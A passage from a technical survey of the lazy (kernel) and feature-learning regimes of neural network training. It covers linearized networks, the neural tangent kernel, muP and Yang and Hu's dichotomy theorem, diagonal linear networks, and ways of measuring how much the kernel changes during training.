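| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |

Linearization lowered test accuracy by 28 points for VGG-11 and 34 for the ResNet. Both linearized networks also did much worse than the two simpler methods, even though those don't learn features either.

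The training accuracies help explain this. The linearized networks classified only 55% and 61% of the training images correctly, even though they have far more weights than they need to fit those images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's eigenvalues are very unequal. Output patterns with small eigenvalues take the longest to learn, so training can end before the network has learned them.

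They computed the eigenvalues for the original VGG-11 on 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives 5,000 patterns. The ten largest eigenvalues (0.2%) were about ten times as large as the others. The rest were roughly proportional to one over their rank, so the 1,000th pattern takes about ten times as long to learn as the 100th. Images made of random pixels produced a similar spectrum, which suggests the problem comes from the linearized VGG-11 itself and not from the photographs.

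### How much fixed features cost

The linearized networks in the table thus had two handicaps, fixed features and unfinished training. Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids the second. Arora, Du and colleagues did this in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), using an algorithm that computes the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Their best kernel, that of an 11-layer network that averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer, reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

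Chizat and colleagues cite this figure as the accuracy of a linearized network whose special design solves the conditioning problem, but it comes from the infinite-width kernel, not from linearizing a finite network. The gradients of one random network give only a noisy approximation of the exact kernel, and Arora and colleagues found that using this approximation can lower accuracy by 5 points, even on the simpler task of telling airplanes from cars.

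The matching finite network, with 1,024 channels per layer, reached 82.9%, only 5.5 points more than the kernel. Arora and colleagues took this gap as evidence that finite width helps. But they also multiplied the finite network's output by 0.05, and a smaller output scale encourages feature learning, so scale may account for part of the gap. Without the averaging step, the kernel did better than the finite network with 6 layers (66.0% against 64.1%) but worse with 21 (64.1% against 75.6%).

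Later that year, a fixed kernel in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89%, almost as high as the standard wide VGG-11. This kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the output layer trains. Its accuracy was improved by mirrored copies of the training images and a form of averaging that imitates small shifts of the image. A well-designed kernel can therefore classify these photographs accurately without feature learning, so fixed features need not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as the 28 points seen with VGG-11.

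The results still support Chizat and colleagues' narrower conclusion that laziness probably doesn't explain the success of the networks people use. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks become lazy under the usual initialization, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Lee and colleagues found a close match between a wide residual network and its linearization, which is compatible with this argument because a network can match its linearization without being accurate.

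### Scales on both sides of the standard one

*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to output scales below the usual one. The researchers divided the output by a number γ, so a small γ makes a network lazy and a large γ makes its features change. They varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers, which process images with the type of architecture used in language models. They used new images at each training step and searched for a suitable learning rate at every γ. In the lazy regime, the best rate was proportional to γ², which matches the division by α² above.

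Networks with different but sufficiently small γ had the same loss curves, which indicates that they had reached the lazy limit. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously observed this in transformers trained on large data sets. The kernel's eigenvalues were again unequal. In a lazy network, ten eigenvalues of the loss's curvature stood out from the rest, one for each class. VGG-11 also had ten.

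Accuracy rose with γ and then levelled off. Networks with a large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough. At very large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping, so a network might learn nothing if training ended too early. Earlier studies that reused a fixed set of examples had found that accuracy declines at large γ. A smaller output scale is therefore not always better, and the best choice seems to depend on the training time and on whether examples repeat.

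Changing α is also a less reliable experiment with some other optimizers. AdamW, which is common in transformer training, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so its steps do not grow with α as those of SGD do. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) examines how this affects grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. A larger α slowed grokking when the learning rate was divided by α², but a smaller α slowed it when the learning rate was constant. Dividing the learning rate also weakens weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, because common software multiplies the two together. With AdamW, an apparent effect of laziness may therefore come from the learning rate or the weight decay.

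## Infinitely wide networks that do learn features

Width makes a network lazy only if the output multiplier shrinks too slowly as the network grows. In the mean-field limit, which multiplies the output by 1/m instead of 1/√m for m hidden units, the hidden activations still change during training. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy limit to a small force that deforms a material elastically without changing its atomic structure, and the mean-field limit to a larger force that does change the structure.

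### Dividing by the width

Take the network with n hidden units that became lazy as it widened, and replace its multiplier of 1/√n by 1/n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx

At input 1, the output is now the average of the products aᵢwᵢ. The initial weights are independent with variance 1, so this average starts close to zero (typically about 0.01 away at width 10,000). If the target is 4, the average product has to rise to 4 at any width. With the old multiplier, the output was √n times the average, so an average product of 0.04 would have been enough at width 10,000.

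The slopes are also smaller than before, so the learning rate has to be n times as large for the output to change at a similar speed. With small enough steps, training then turns each incoming weight wᵢ into about 1.60wᵢ + 1.25aᵢ and each outgoing weight aᵢ into about 1.60aᵢ + 1.25wᵢ. These coefficients are the same at every large width. A typical weight of size 1 moves by 1.39, so the relative distance is 139%, compared with 2% for the lazy version at width 10,000. The two weights of a unit are unrelated at the start of training, but by the end they have a correlation of 0.97.

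Since the output is an average over units, we can follow the distribution of the pairs (wᵢ, aᵢ) instead of the individual units. In this example, the distribution starts as a round cloud of points and stretches along a diagonal. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, hence the name "mean-field limit". Simon and colleagues trace the idea of scaling down the output to papers on two-layer networks from 2018 and 2019 by Mei and colleagues, by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and by Chizat and Bach.

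Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that an infinitely wide network of this linear kind has the same outputs throughout training as a small network with one hidden unit for each input and each output. Our example has one input and one output, so two hidden units suffice. Their incoming weights start at 0 and 1 and their outgoing weights at 1 and 0, with no randomness.

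### Every layer at any depth

Deeper networks also have matrices between hidden layers, with n² weights each. Yang and Hu start from the standard parametrization, PyTorch's default, in which the hidden and output weights have variance 1/n. They follow one gradient step on the middle matrix of a network with two hidden layers.

The update is an outer product. Its entry in row i and column j is proportional to the derivative of the output with respect to unit i of the second layer times the activation of unit j in the first. If the network sees the same input again, each first-layer activation is multiplied by its own earlier value. These n products are all positive, so they add up to about n. The output changes by about n times the learning rate, so the learning rate must shrink like 1/n to keep that change from growing with width. But at that rate the second layer's activations change only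 like 1/√n, so the network becomes lazy as it widens.

Dividing the output by a further √n solves this problem for the middle matrix. The output now responds less to the activations, so the learning rate can stay constant as the network widens, and the change in the second layer's activations doesn't shrink.

The output starts close to zero because the output weights are unrelated to the activations, so their products mostly cancel. Training shifts the activations towards the output weights, so the products tend to have the same sign and their sum no longer shrinks with width.

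The first layer still needs a separate correction, because its activations would change only in proportion to 1/n. Yang and Hu therefore rescale its weights to make its gradient n times larger. They call the result the maximal update parametrization, or μP, because every weight matrix moves as much as it can without making the activations or outputs diverge. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field parametrization. Simon and colleagues also credit Geiger and colleagues (2020) with extending the idea to deep networks.

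Yang and Hu checked the predicted learning rates by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at several widths n. The largest usable rate fell like 1/n in the standard parametrization and stayed constant in μP. They stress that a standard network of finite width can still learn features and loses this ability only in the infinite-width limit.

### A theorem that allows only two limits

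Yang and Hu then consider a family of parametrizations. Each weight matrix is n^(−a) times a matrix of trainable numbers, which start with variance n^(−2b). The learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers.

| | Kernel (NTK) | Standard, rate ∝ 1/n | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix: a, b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −½, ½ |
| Hidden matrices: a, b | ½, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |
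| Output matrix: a, b | ½, 0 | 0, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Learning rate: c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the last hidden activations | n^(−½) | n^(−½) | constant |

A parametrization is stable if the hidden activations start at a size that doesn't depend on n, and neither they nor the outputs grow without bound as n increases. It is nontrivial if training still changes the outputs at infinite width. The theorem says that every stable and nontrivial parametrization in the family has one of two limits:

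- **Feature learning.** The activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish.
- **The kernel regime.** Each step changes the output on any input x by −η K(x, xₜ) times the slope of the loss at the current training example xₜ, where K is a kernel that stays fixed.

No parametrization in the family has both properties. Which limit it has depends on a single exponent r, because the change in the last hidden layer's activations scales like n^(−r):

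r = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + min(2a_first + 1, 2a_hidden)

If the hidden matrices have different values of a, the formula uses the smallest. Features change in the limit if r is 0, and the limit is a kernel method if r is positive. For μP, r = 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for the NTK parametrization, r = ½ + 0 − 1 + 1 = ½.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks trained by SGD for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. Its proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Yang and Hu expect it to hold for nonlinear units in general, but it fails for linear ones. If only the first weight matrix of a linear network with one hidden layer is trained, the network both learns features and follows a fixed kernel.

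This exception also shows that the two limits aren't opposites by definition. The theorem rules out cases that the definitions alone would allow, such as a limit in which each change in the output depends on the square of the error.

This result is less informative about finite networks. With r = 0.1 the limit is a kernel method, but widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units would reduce the change in activations by only about a third. A parametrization can therefore be lazy in the infinite-width limit and still learn many features at any practical width.

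Yang and Hu also prove that the output in any feature-learning limit starts at zero and stays deterministic, so for a given order of the data, almost every random initialization leads to the same function. Kernel-limit networks, by contrast, can keep differences that come from their initial outputs. In the example above, the weights moved by 139% of their initial norm, yet training could have produced only one function. A long distance therefore doesn't by itself imply a wide search or several possible outcomes. Networks of finite width can still learn different functions from different random initializations.

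### Tests on words and handwritten characters

Features matter most in transfer learning, which reuses them on a new task. In linear transfer learning, practitioners pretrain a network on one task, then train a new output layer on its hidden activations for another. The result depends only on the inner products between the activation vectors of different inputs, divided by n. In the kernel limit, these inner products keep their initial values, so pretraining has no effect. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining also has no effect in this limit when practitioners train all the layers on the new task.

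They tested this on analogies, such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?", using Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word so that similar words have similar vectors. Infinitely wide feature-learning networks beat both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached the infinite one as they widened. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors for American cities and states, the two groups were placed essentially at random in the kernel limit, partly separated at width 64 and clearly separated in the infinitely wide feature-learning network.

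The kernel limit was bound to fail on Word2Vec because this is a linear transfer task. The second experiment, a fairer comparison, tested whether networks could recognize new characters from a handful of labelled examples. It used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks were trained with MAML, a method for finding weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. MAML keeps the pretrained output layer, so the kernel limit could in principle benefit from pretraining. It still did far worse than the feature-learning limit, which again outperformed the finite networks.

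Both experiments computed the feature-learning limit for linear networks with one hidden layer. For nonlinear networks, the amount of computation needed to find the limit exactly grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu therefore checked the nonlinear theory over only a few steps, comparing it with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 with 100 random initializations each. The losses agreed with the theory, though the networks with quadratic units approached the limit more slowly than the linear ones. The experiments on words and characters show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but they don't show how well a deep nonlinear network would do in the same limit.

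### When 1.6% is a large change

The Euclidean distance between a deep network's initial and final weights can be small even if its features change completely. For example, a hidden matrix at width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. If their variance is 1/4,096, the matrix's Frobenius norm is about √4,096, or 64, while its spectral norm is close to 2, as is usual for large random square matrices with this variance.

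An activation vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has length 64. The random matrix stretches some directions by a factor of 2, but it roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, so the next layer's entries also have a typical size of 1.

An update from a single example is an outer product, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. In μP these norms don't shrink with width. Suppose they are 1. The update's input direction is the activation vector that produced it, so the update has its full effect on that vector. It adds a vector of length 64, and every activation in the next layer changes by about its own size. The kernel limit's update has the same form but is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 64 here.

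| Change to the matrix | Relative Frobenius distance | Relative spectral distance | Change in a typical activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP update | 1.6% | 50% | 1 |
| Kernel-limit update | 0.024% | 0.8% | 0.016 |
| Random change with Frobenius norm 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.016 |

The μP update and the random change move the matrix equally far, but the μP update has 64 times the effect on the activations. The random change has the same effect on the activations as the kernel-limit update, although it moves the matrix 64 times as far. We therefore can't tell whether the network is lazy from the relative Frobenius distance, which is the usual relative distance applied to one matrix.

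After a fixed number of steps, the relative distance of a hidden matrix shrinks like 1/√n in μP and like 1/n in the kernel limit. Lee and colleagues measured the 1/n rate in their networks. The first and last matrices of a μP network still move by a constant fraction of their initial norms, as in the two-layer example. But nearly all the weights of a wide network with several hidden layers are in the matrices between those layers, so the relative distance of the whole network also tends to zero, even though the network learns features.

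The spectral norm tracks the change in features better here because it measures the largest effect on any input direction. However, it doesn't show whether the data contain that direction, and it can miss how many directions have changed. If 4,096 updates of norm 1 all had separate input and output directions, the Frobenius distance would reach 100% while the spectral distance stayed at 50%. Long training can therefore produce a large Frobenius distance even in μP, and that distance would partly reflect how many different directions the matrix had learned.

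### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, prove that the rescaling of gradients in optimizers such as Adam and AdamW doesn't prevent laziness, although it could plausibly have done so by raising the effective learning rate. Essentially the same dichotomy between feature learning and kernel limits holds for any optimizer that processes gradients entry by entry. The main difference is that in the kernel limit, the outputs still evolve without any change in the features but no longer depend linearly on the errors. The paper also derives both kinds of limit for a very general class of architectures.

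Adam's first step shows why its learning rate needs a different scaling. The step essentially keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a single example, the resulting matrix of +1s and −1s is still an outer product, and at width 4,096 its spectral norm is 4,096. An update of norm 1 then requires a learning rate of 1/4,096 for the hidden matrix, and that rate has to halve if the width doubles.

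Practitioners mainly use μP to choose learning rates for large models, as Simon and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey. The learning rate is a constant times a power of the width. The theory gives the exponent, so practitioners can tune the constant on a small model and use it for a large one. The survey illustrates this with transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell with width in the standard parametrization and stayed nearly constant in μP.

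No one has fully explained why this works so well. The theorems take the width to infinity at a fixed training time, whereas real models have widths much smaller than the number of examples they train on. The method is useful only if the best learning rate settles at widths that are practical to test. According to Simon and colleagues, work by Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) suggests that a few spectral statistics settle quickly as width grows in μP and roughly determine the best settings.

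Researchers are also extending the method to depth, which again has more than one limit. In a residual network, one can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and that it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. Models with several expert subnetworks add further choices, such as the number and size of the experts.

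### Whether wider is better, and what counts as a feature

In Yang and Hu's experiments, finite networks did better as they approached the infinite limit. Simon and colleagues call the general belief behind such comparisons the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a practical network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, and its finite size saves resources but typically worsens performance. They note that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

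*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) provides an apparent counterexample. A teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, some much more important than others, generated noisy targets. Students trained with Adam did worse once their width passed a critical value, because the extra units fitted directions that the data were insufficient to reveal. A full-width student avoids this problem if it averages over all possible weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. The harm therefore seems to come from how the wide students trained rather than from their width. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which Simon and colleagues would give up only if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

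Nguyen and Barbier also use the word "feature" differently from Yang and Hu. For them, a feature is the direction in input space that one of the teacher's units responds to, and a student has learned it if one of its own directions overlaps with the teacher's. Their calculations, which are not rigorous but agree with simulations, predict that features become learnable one at a time as the amount of data increases, with the overlap jumping from zero each time.

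The two definitions can conflict. If a student's hidden units move far to fit noise, its activations change, so it is learning features by Yang and Hu's definition, even though those units have learned nothing by Nguyen and Barbier's.

A change in activations is arguably not enough for feature learning. If training only rotated all the activation vectors together, every activation could change while the similarities between inputs stayed the same, and a new output layer would perform no better. Yang and Hu's theorem excludes this case for stable, nontrivial parametrizations in their family, because activations there change in the limit exactly when their inner products do. Their definition also requires that the change in a typical single activation not vanish as the width grows. This settles what to divide the change by, on which St-Arnaud and colleagues took a different view.

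Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the word "feature" in another sense, typically to mean a variable that the network represents in its activations, preferably one that people can understand. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems. They consider the distinction between lazy and feature-learning networks more precise than the interpretability concepts but less informative about meaning, and ask how the two are connected.

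Nguyen and Barbier's criterion is the most direct check that a network has learned something true about its task, but it requires a known teacher. For networks trained on photographs or text, which have no known teacher, researchers can measure how much the activations or the kernel changed, but they need separate evidence, such as accuracy on new inputs, to tell whether the change was useful.

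## A linear model that can be solved exactly

For most networks, nobody can list the other settings of the weights that would have fitted the training data equally well. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model simple enough for us to compare the fit that training reaches with the alternatives. Like ordinary linear regression, it multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, but every coefficient is a difference of two squares:

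f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The model with weights u and v is a *diagonal linear network*, a two-layer network without nonlinear units in which each hidden unit connects to a single input. It can represent the same functions as linear regression. But training adjusts u and v instead of β, and this affects which function training produces when many fit the data.

All the weights start at the same value s, so every coefficient starts at zero. Because the network has two layers, s² has the same role here as the output scale α.

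### What gradient flow minimizes

In gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. When uᵢ grows by some factor, vᵢ shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays at s². The logarithm of the factor is a weighted sum of the values that input i takes in the training examples. In terms of the coefficients, this means

arcsinh(βᵢ / 2s²) = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ

Here xₙᵢ is input i of example n, νₙ is a number specific to example n, and arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

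Woodworth and colleagues then look for a function Q whose slope with respect to βᵢ is the left side of this equation. At a fit that satisfies the equation, no small move to another exact fit changes Q to first order, because such a move leaves the output on every training example the same. Q is also convex, so this fit has the lowest Q of all exact fits. Integrating the slope gives

Q(β) = s² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/s²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

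The theorem holds for every s, provided that gradient flow reaches an exact fit. Training never computes Q. Its bias toward a low Q comes entirely from the starting point and the way the weights enter the model.

If the coefficients are small compared with s², q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large s leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. This is the lazy limit, and kernel regression gives the same answer. If the coefficients are large compared with s², q(z) grows roughly like |z| log |z|. As s goes to zero, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for all the nonzero coefficients, and training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. This preference, which no kernel produces, usually leads to sparse fits, in which most coefficients are zero.

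### Two coefficients and one data point

Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 5. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 5 fit it exactly. Of these fits, (2, 1) has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and (2.5, 0) has the smallest sum of their absolute values. Solving the equation above gives the fit that gradient flow reaches from each initial scale.

| Initial weight s | Coefficients reached | Displacement | Relative distance |
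|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.000, 1.000) | 0.079 | 0.4% |
| 1 | (2.038, 0.925) | 0.742 | 37% |
| 0.1 | (2.422, 0.155) | 1.491 | 745% |
| 0.01 | (2.492, 0.016) | 1.573 | 7,865% |

The first input is twice the second, so the logarithm of u₁ grows twice as much as that of u₂. At s = 10, u₁ grows by 0.5% and u₂ by 0.25%. Compounding hardly matters for changes this small, so the coefficients come out in the ratio 2 to 1. At s = 0.01, u₁ has to grow 158-fold, while u₂ grows by the square root of that, 12.6-fold. After squaring, the first coefficient is 158 times as large as the second.

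The displacement at s = 10 agrees with the lazy formula from the section on very wide networks. At the small scales, the displacement levels off near 1.58, the square root of 2.5, because the weights start almost at zero and u₁ has to end near that value. The relative distance keeps growing only because the initial norm keeps shrinking. Even when the relative distance is 7,865%, the initial weights and the data completely determine the outcome.

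The relative sizes of the initial weights also affect the solution, but only in the lazy limit. If u₂ and v₂ start twice as large as u₁ and v₁, a large scale leads to (1.25, 2.5) instead of (2, 1), while a very small scale still leads to (2.5, 0). Woodworth and colleagues prove this in general whenever no initial weight is zero, so the solution depends less on the initial weights when the network moves farther relative to their size.

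### When the sparse solution is better

Whether a small scale helps depends on the task. Woodworth and colleagues consider a regression with d inputs, of which only r affect the target. Of the fits that match the training data perfectly, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values generalizes well once the number of examples is proportional to r log d. The one with the smallest sum of squares needs a number of examples proportional to d.

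Training from a small scale starts more slowly, however, because weights of exactly zero never move and weights near zero move slowly. The sparse limit can also be very hard to reach. With inputs of 1 and 0.9 and a target of 1, the sparse fit is (1, 0), but the second weight grows almost as fast as the first, and bringing its coefficient down to 0.01 requires an s of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove that s may have to be exponentially small to approach the sparse limit, while a polynomially large s is enough to approach the lazy one. They suggest using the largest scale at which the model still generalizes. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initializations were right at the edge of the kernel regime.

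A wider model separates the effects of width and scale. Its output depends on the product of two matrices that share an inner dimension k, the width. If the initial product has entries of size σ, the regime depends on σ√k, though the proof covers only a special class of data. At a width of one million and σ = 0.01, σ√k is 10, so the model can be fairly lazy even though its initial outputs are tiny. In experiments on filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix (one whose rows are combinations of a few patterns), the model recovered the matrix when σ√k was small. In the kernel regime, recovery would require a number of observed entries proportional to the size of the whole matrix.

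### Does training find the nearest fit?

In linear regression, where the slopes never change, gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to its starting point. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, a LessWrong post, extends this claim to neural networks. It argues that large networks' weights change very little during training, so a quadratic approximation of the loss should work well. On this account, gradient descent should go straight to the closest point on the surface of perfect fits, because the gradient near that surface is perpendicular to it. Noise from SGD should push the weights along the surface but roughly average out.

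Jobst Heitzig disagreed in a comment on the post, arguing that gradient descent uses only local information, can take a very nonlinear path, and keeps no record of where it started. Heitzig also suggested a method that would take the starting point into account, called "stochastic cone descent" in *All of Jobst Heitzig's Comments + Replies*. It would choose the direction within some angle of the gradient that best keeps the weights near their initial values. In *replacing the SGD with something that takes the shortest*, a discussion of the same idea, someone replied that this probably wouldn't change the dynamics much more than momentum or Adam does.

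In the diagonal network, how closely training approaches the exact fit nearest the start depends on the scale s. In the example with inputs 2 and 1, the nearest fit and the fit reached by training agree to three decimal places at s = 10. At s = 1, the nearest fit is (2.089, 0.821), which is 0.733 from the start, while training ends at (2.038, 0.925), which is 0.742 away. At s = 0.01, the distances differ by only 0.1% (1.571 and 1.573), but the second coefficient is 45 times as large in the fit reached by training (0.016) as in the nearest fit (0.0004).

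Woodworth and colleagues show that the two rules agree in both limits and differ in between. The rules approach the sparse limit at very different rates. With inputs of 1 and 0.9, the nearest fit has a second coefficient of 0.01 when s is about 0.01, but the fit that training reaches has that coefficient only when s is down to the 10⁻¹⁰ calculated above. Distance in weight space therefore can't explain the value of s at which the transition happens, even in this model.

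In deeper models, gradient flow no longer reaches the exact fit nearest to the start, even at small scales. Let each coefficient βᵢ be uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D, where D is the depth. When the start is close to zero, the nearest exact fit minimizes the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D), which for D above 2 favours sparse fits more strongly than the sum of |βᵢ| does. Gradient flow on the squared loss still approaches the fit with the smallest sum of |βᵢ| at any depth, which Woodworth and colleagues call surprising.

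Two training examples have inputs (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), and both have a target of 1. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5) each fit both examples exactly. The distances to these fits from a start very close to zero are as follows.

| Depth | Distance to (1, 1, 0) | Distance to (0, 0, 2.5) | Fit that training approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.36 | (1, 1, 0) |

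At depth 3, training does not reach the nearer fit. The data push the third weight less strongly than the other two, so the other two grow first and remove the errors before the third has grown much. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the fit that training reaches does change with depth and matches the 2/D rule.

Depth also makes the sparse limit easier to reach, because the scale only has to be polynomially small when D is at least 3. For inputs of 1 and 0.9 at depth 3, an s of about 0.03 is small enough to bring the second coefficient down to 0.01.

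The forum post's argument therefore holds in lazy training, where its premise is true. Its worked examples are all linear regressions, so they don't test the argument outside lazy training. The post also concludes that training roughly draws a sample from the initial distribution of weights, restricted to those that fit the data. This second step relies on approximations that the post calls hand-wavy, such as ignoring differences in the curvature of the surface. Lee and colleagues showed that the distribution produced by training differs from this restricted one in infinitely wide networks when all the layers train, so the second step can fail even in lazy training.

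### Unequal layers

The regime depends on the imbalance between the layers as well as the size of the initial weights. Because u² − v² equals (u − v)(u + v), each coefficient is also the product of an incoming weight w = u − v and an outgoing weight a = u + v. Starting with u = v = s means starting with w = 0 and a = 2s, which makes the layers as unequal as they can be. Reducing s reduces both the size of the weights and this imbalance.

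A linear network with two weights, a and w, has output f = aw at input 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − w² constant at some value λ. The neural tangent kernel is a² + w² = √(λ² + 4f²), so changes in the output have little effect on it when |λ| is much larger than |f|. Suppose the target is 1 and three of these networks start with the same norm, 2, and errors of the same size.

| Start (w, a) | Initial output | Kernel | Hidden activation | Displacement |
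|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 4 → 2 | 1.41 → 1.00 | 0.59 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 → 4.47 | 0 → 0.49 | 0.49 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 → 4.47 | 2 → 2.06 | 0.49 |

The balanced network's kernel changes by 50% and the unbalanced networks' kernels by 12%, although the displacements are similar. Of the two unbalanced networks, in the one with a large outgoing weight, almost all the learning happens in the incoming weight, and the hidden activation changes substantially while the kernel stays nearly fixed. This resembles the exception that Yang and Hu noted for linear networks in which only the first layer trains.

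Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the corresponding problem for two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They require the difference between the layers' weight products, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, to start as λ times the identity matrix, which it then remains throughout training. A standard random initialization comes to satisfy this condition as the network widens. The solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. It gives the outputs, the hidden similarities between inputs and the kernel at every moment, and shows that networks with the same overall scale can train lazily or learn features depending on λ.

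Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solve networks of any width with any initial weights, but only for data that lie along a single line. In their solution, the square of the learning speed is the sum of two terms, one that depends on the target and one that depends on the initial weights. The network is in the kernel regime when the second term dominates. For the one-unit network above, these are the two terms under the square root, up to a constant factor. Xu and Ziyin also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from initial weights multiplied by different constants. All the networks classified every training image correctly, but those with larger initial weights did worse on test images. Initial scale therefore seems to affect which exact fit a nonlinear network learns too, though the experiment doesn't show which function, if any, corresponds to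 Q.

According to *Get rich quick* (2024), rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers, while nonlinear networks can learn features faster if an imbalance makes the earlier layers learn more quickly. This is plausible because changing a ReLU's incoming weights also changes which inputs activate it, and therefore the kernel. In experiments, this kind of imbalance made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data.

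### Adding noise

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) examine whether the randomness of SGD changes what linear networks learn from small initial weights. A teacher matrix generates the targets. Without noise, the network learns the teacher's modes (pairs of an input and an output direction) from strongest to weakest. In a two-layer network, the learned strength m of a mode with true strength S grows at the rate 2(S − m)m. If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network reaches half the first mode's strength at time 1.04 and half the second's at time 3.45.

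SGD slowed learning but didn't change the order in which the modes were learned. The noise along each mode peaked before the student had fully learned that mode, then faded. When the targets contained no noise, the final strengths were the same as under gradient flow. The derivation assumes balanced layers whose directions already match the teacher's, but the pattern also held in experiments that relaxed these assumptions.

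This is evidence against the idea that SGD noise makes these networks search widely. But the main analysis uses fresh data that determine the teacher completely, so only one function is correct. When a diagonal network has more coefficients than examples, many functions can fit the data, and noise does seem to affect which one SGD finds. Corlouer and colleagues cite Pesme and colleagues (2021), who found that SGD leads diagonal networks to sparser solutions than gradient flow does, and Varre and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that noise makes the outcome in linear networks less dependent on the initial weights.

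## Image classifiers of ordinary size

In the solvable models above, a few numbers fixed before training determine the regime, but no comparable formula exists for an ordinary convolutional network. The distance the network's weights move doesn't reliably indicate the regime either, since a wide μP network can learn new features while the relative distance its weights move tends to zero. Researchers therefore compute the neural tangent kernel at different times during training and measure how much it has changed.

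### Two measures of kernel change

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, compute the kernel for every pair of test images at the start and end of training. Their measure is the relative kernel change,

‖Θ_end − Θ₀‖ / ‖Θ₀‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel values. It is zero if training is perfectly lazy and 1 if the change is as large as the initial kernel.

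In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measure the distance between two kernel matrices by treating each as one long vector and subtracting the cosine of the angle between the vectors from 1. This distance does not depend on the overall size of either kernel.

Suppose the kernel matrix for two examples starts as [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

| Final kernel | Relative kernel change | Kernel distance |
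|---|---|---|
| [[4, 2], [2, 4]] | 100% | 0 |
| [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 45% | 0.11 |

In the first row, the kernel has doubled. This speeds up learning as a higher learning rate would, but kernel regression gives the same predictions with either matrix. In the second row, the two examples no longer count as similar, so correcting the output on one doesn't affect the other. The relative kernel change is smaller in this row, even though this is the only row where predictions on new inputs would differ. A large relative change can therefore come partly from growth in the kernel's overall size.

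### Where the two regimes meet

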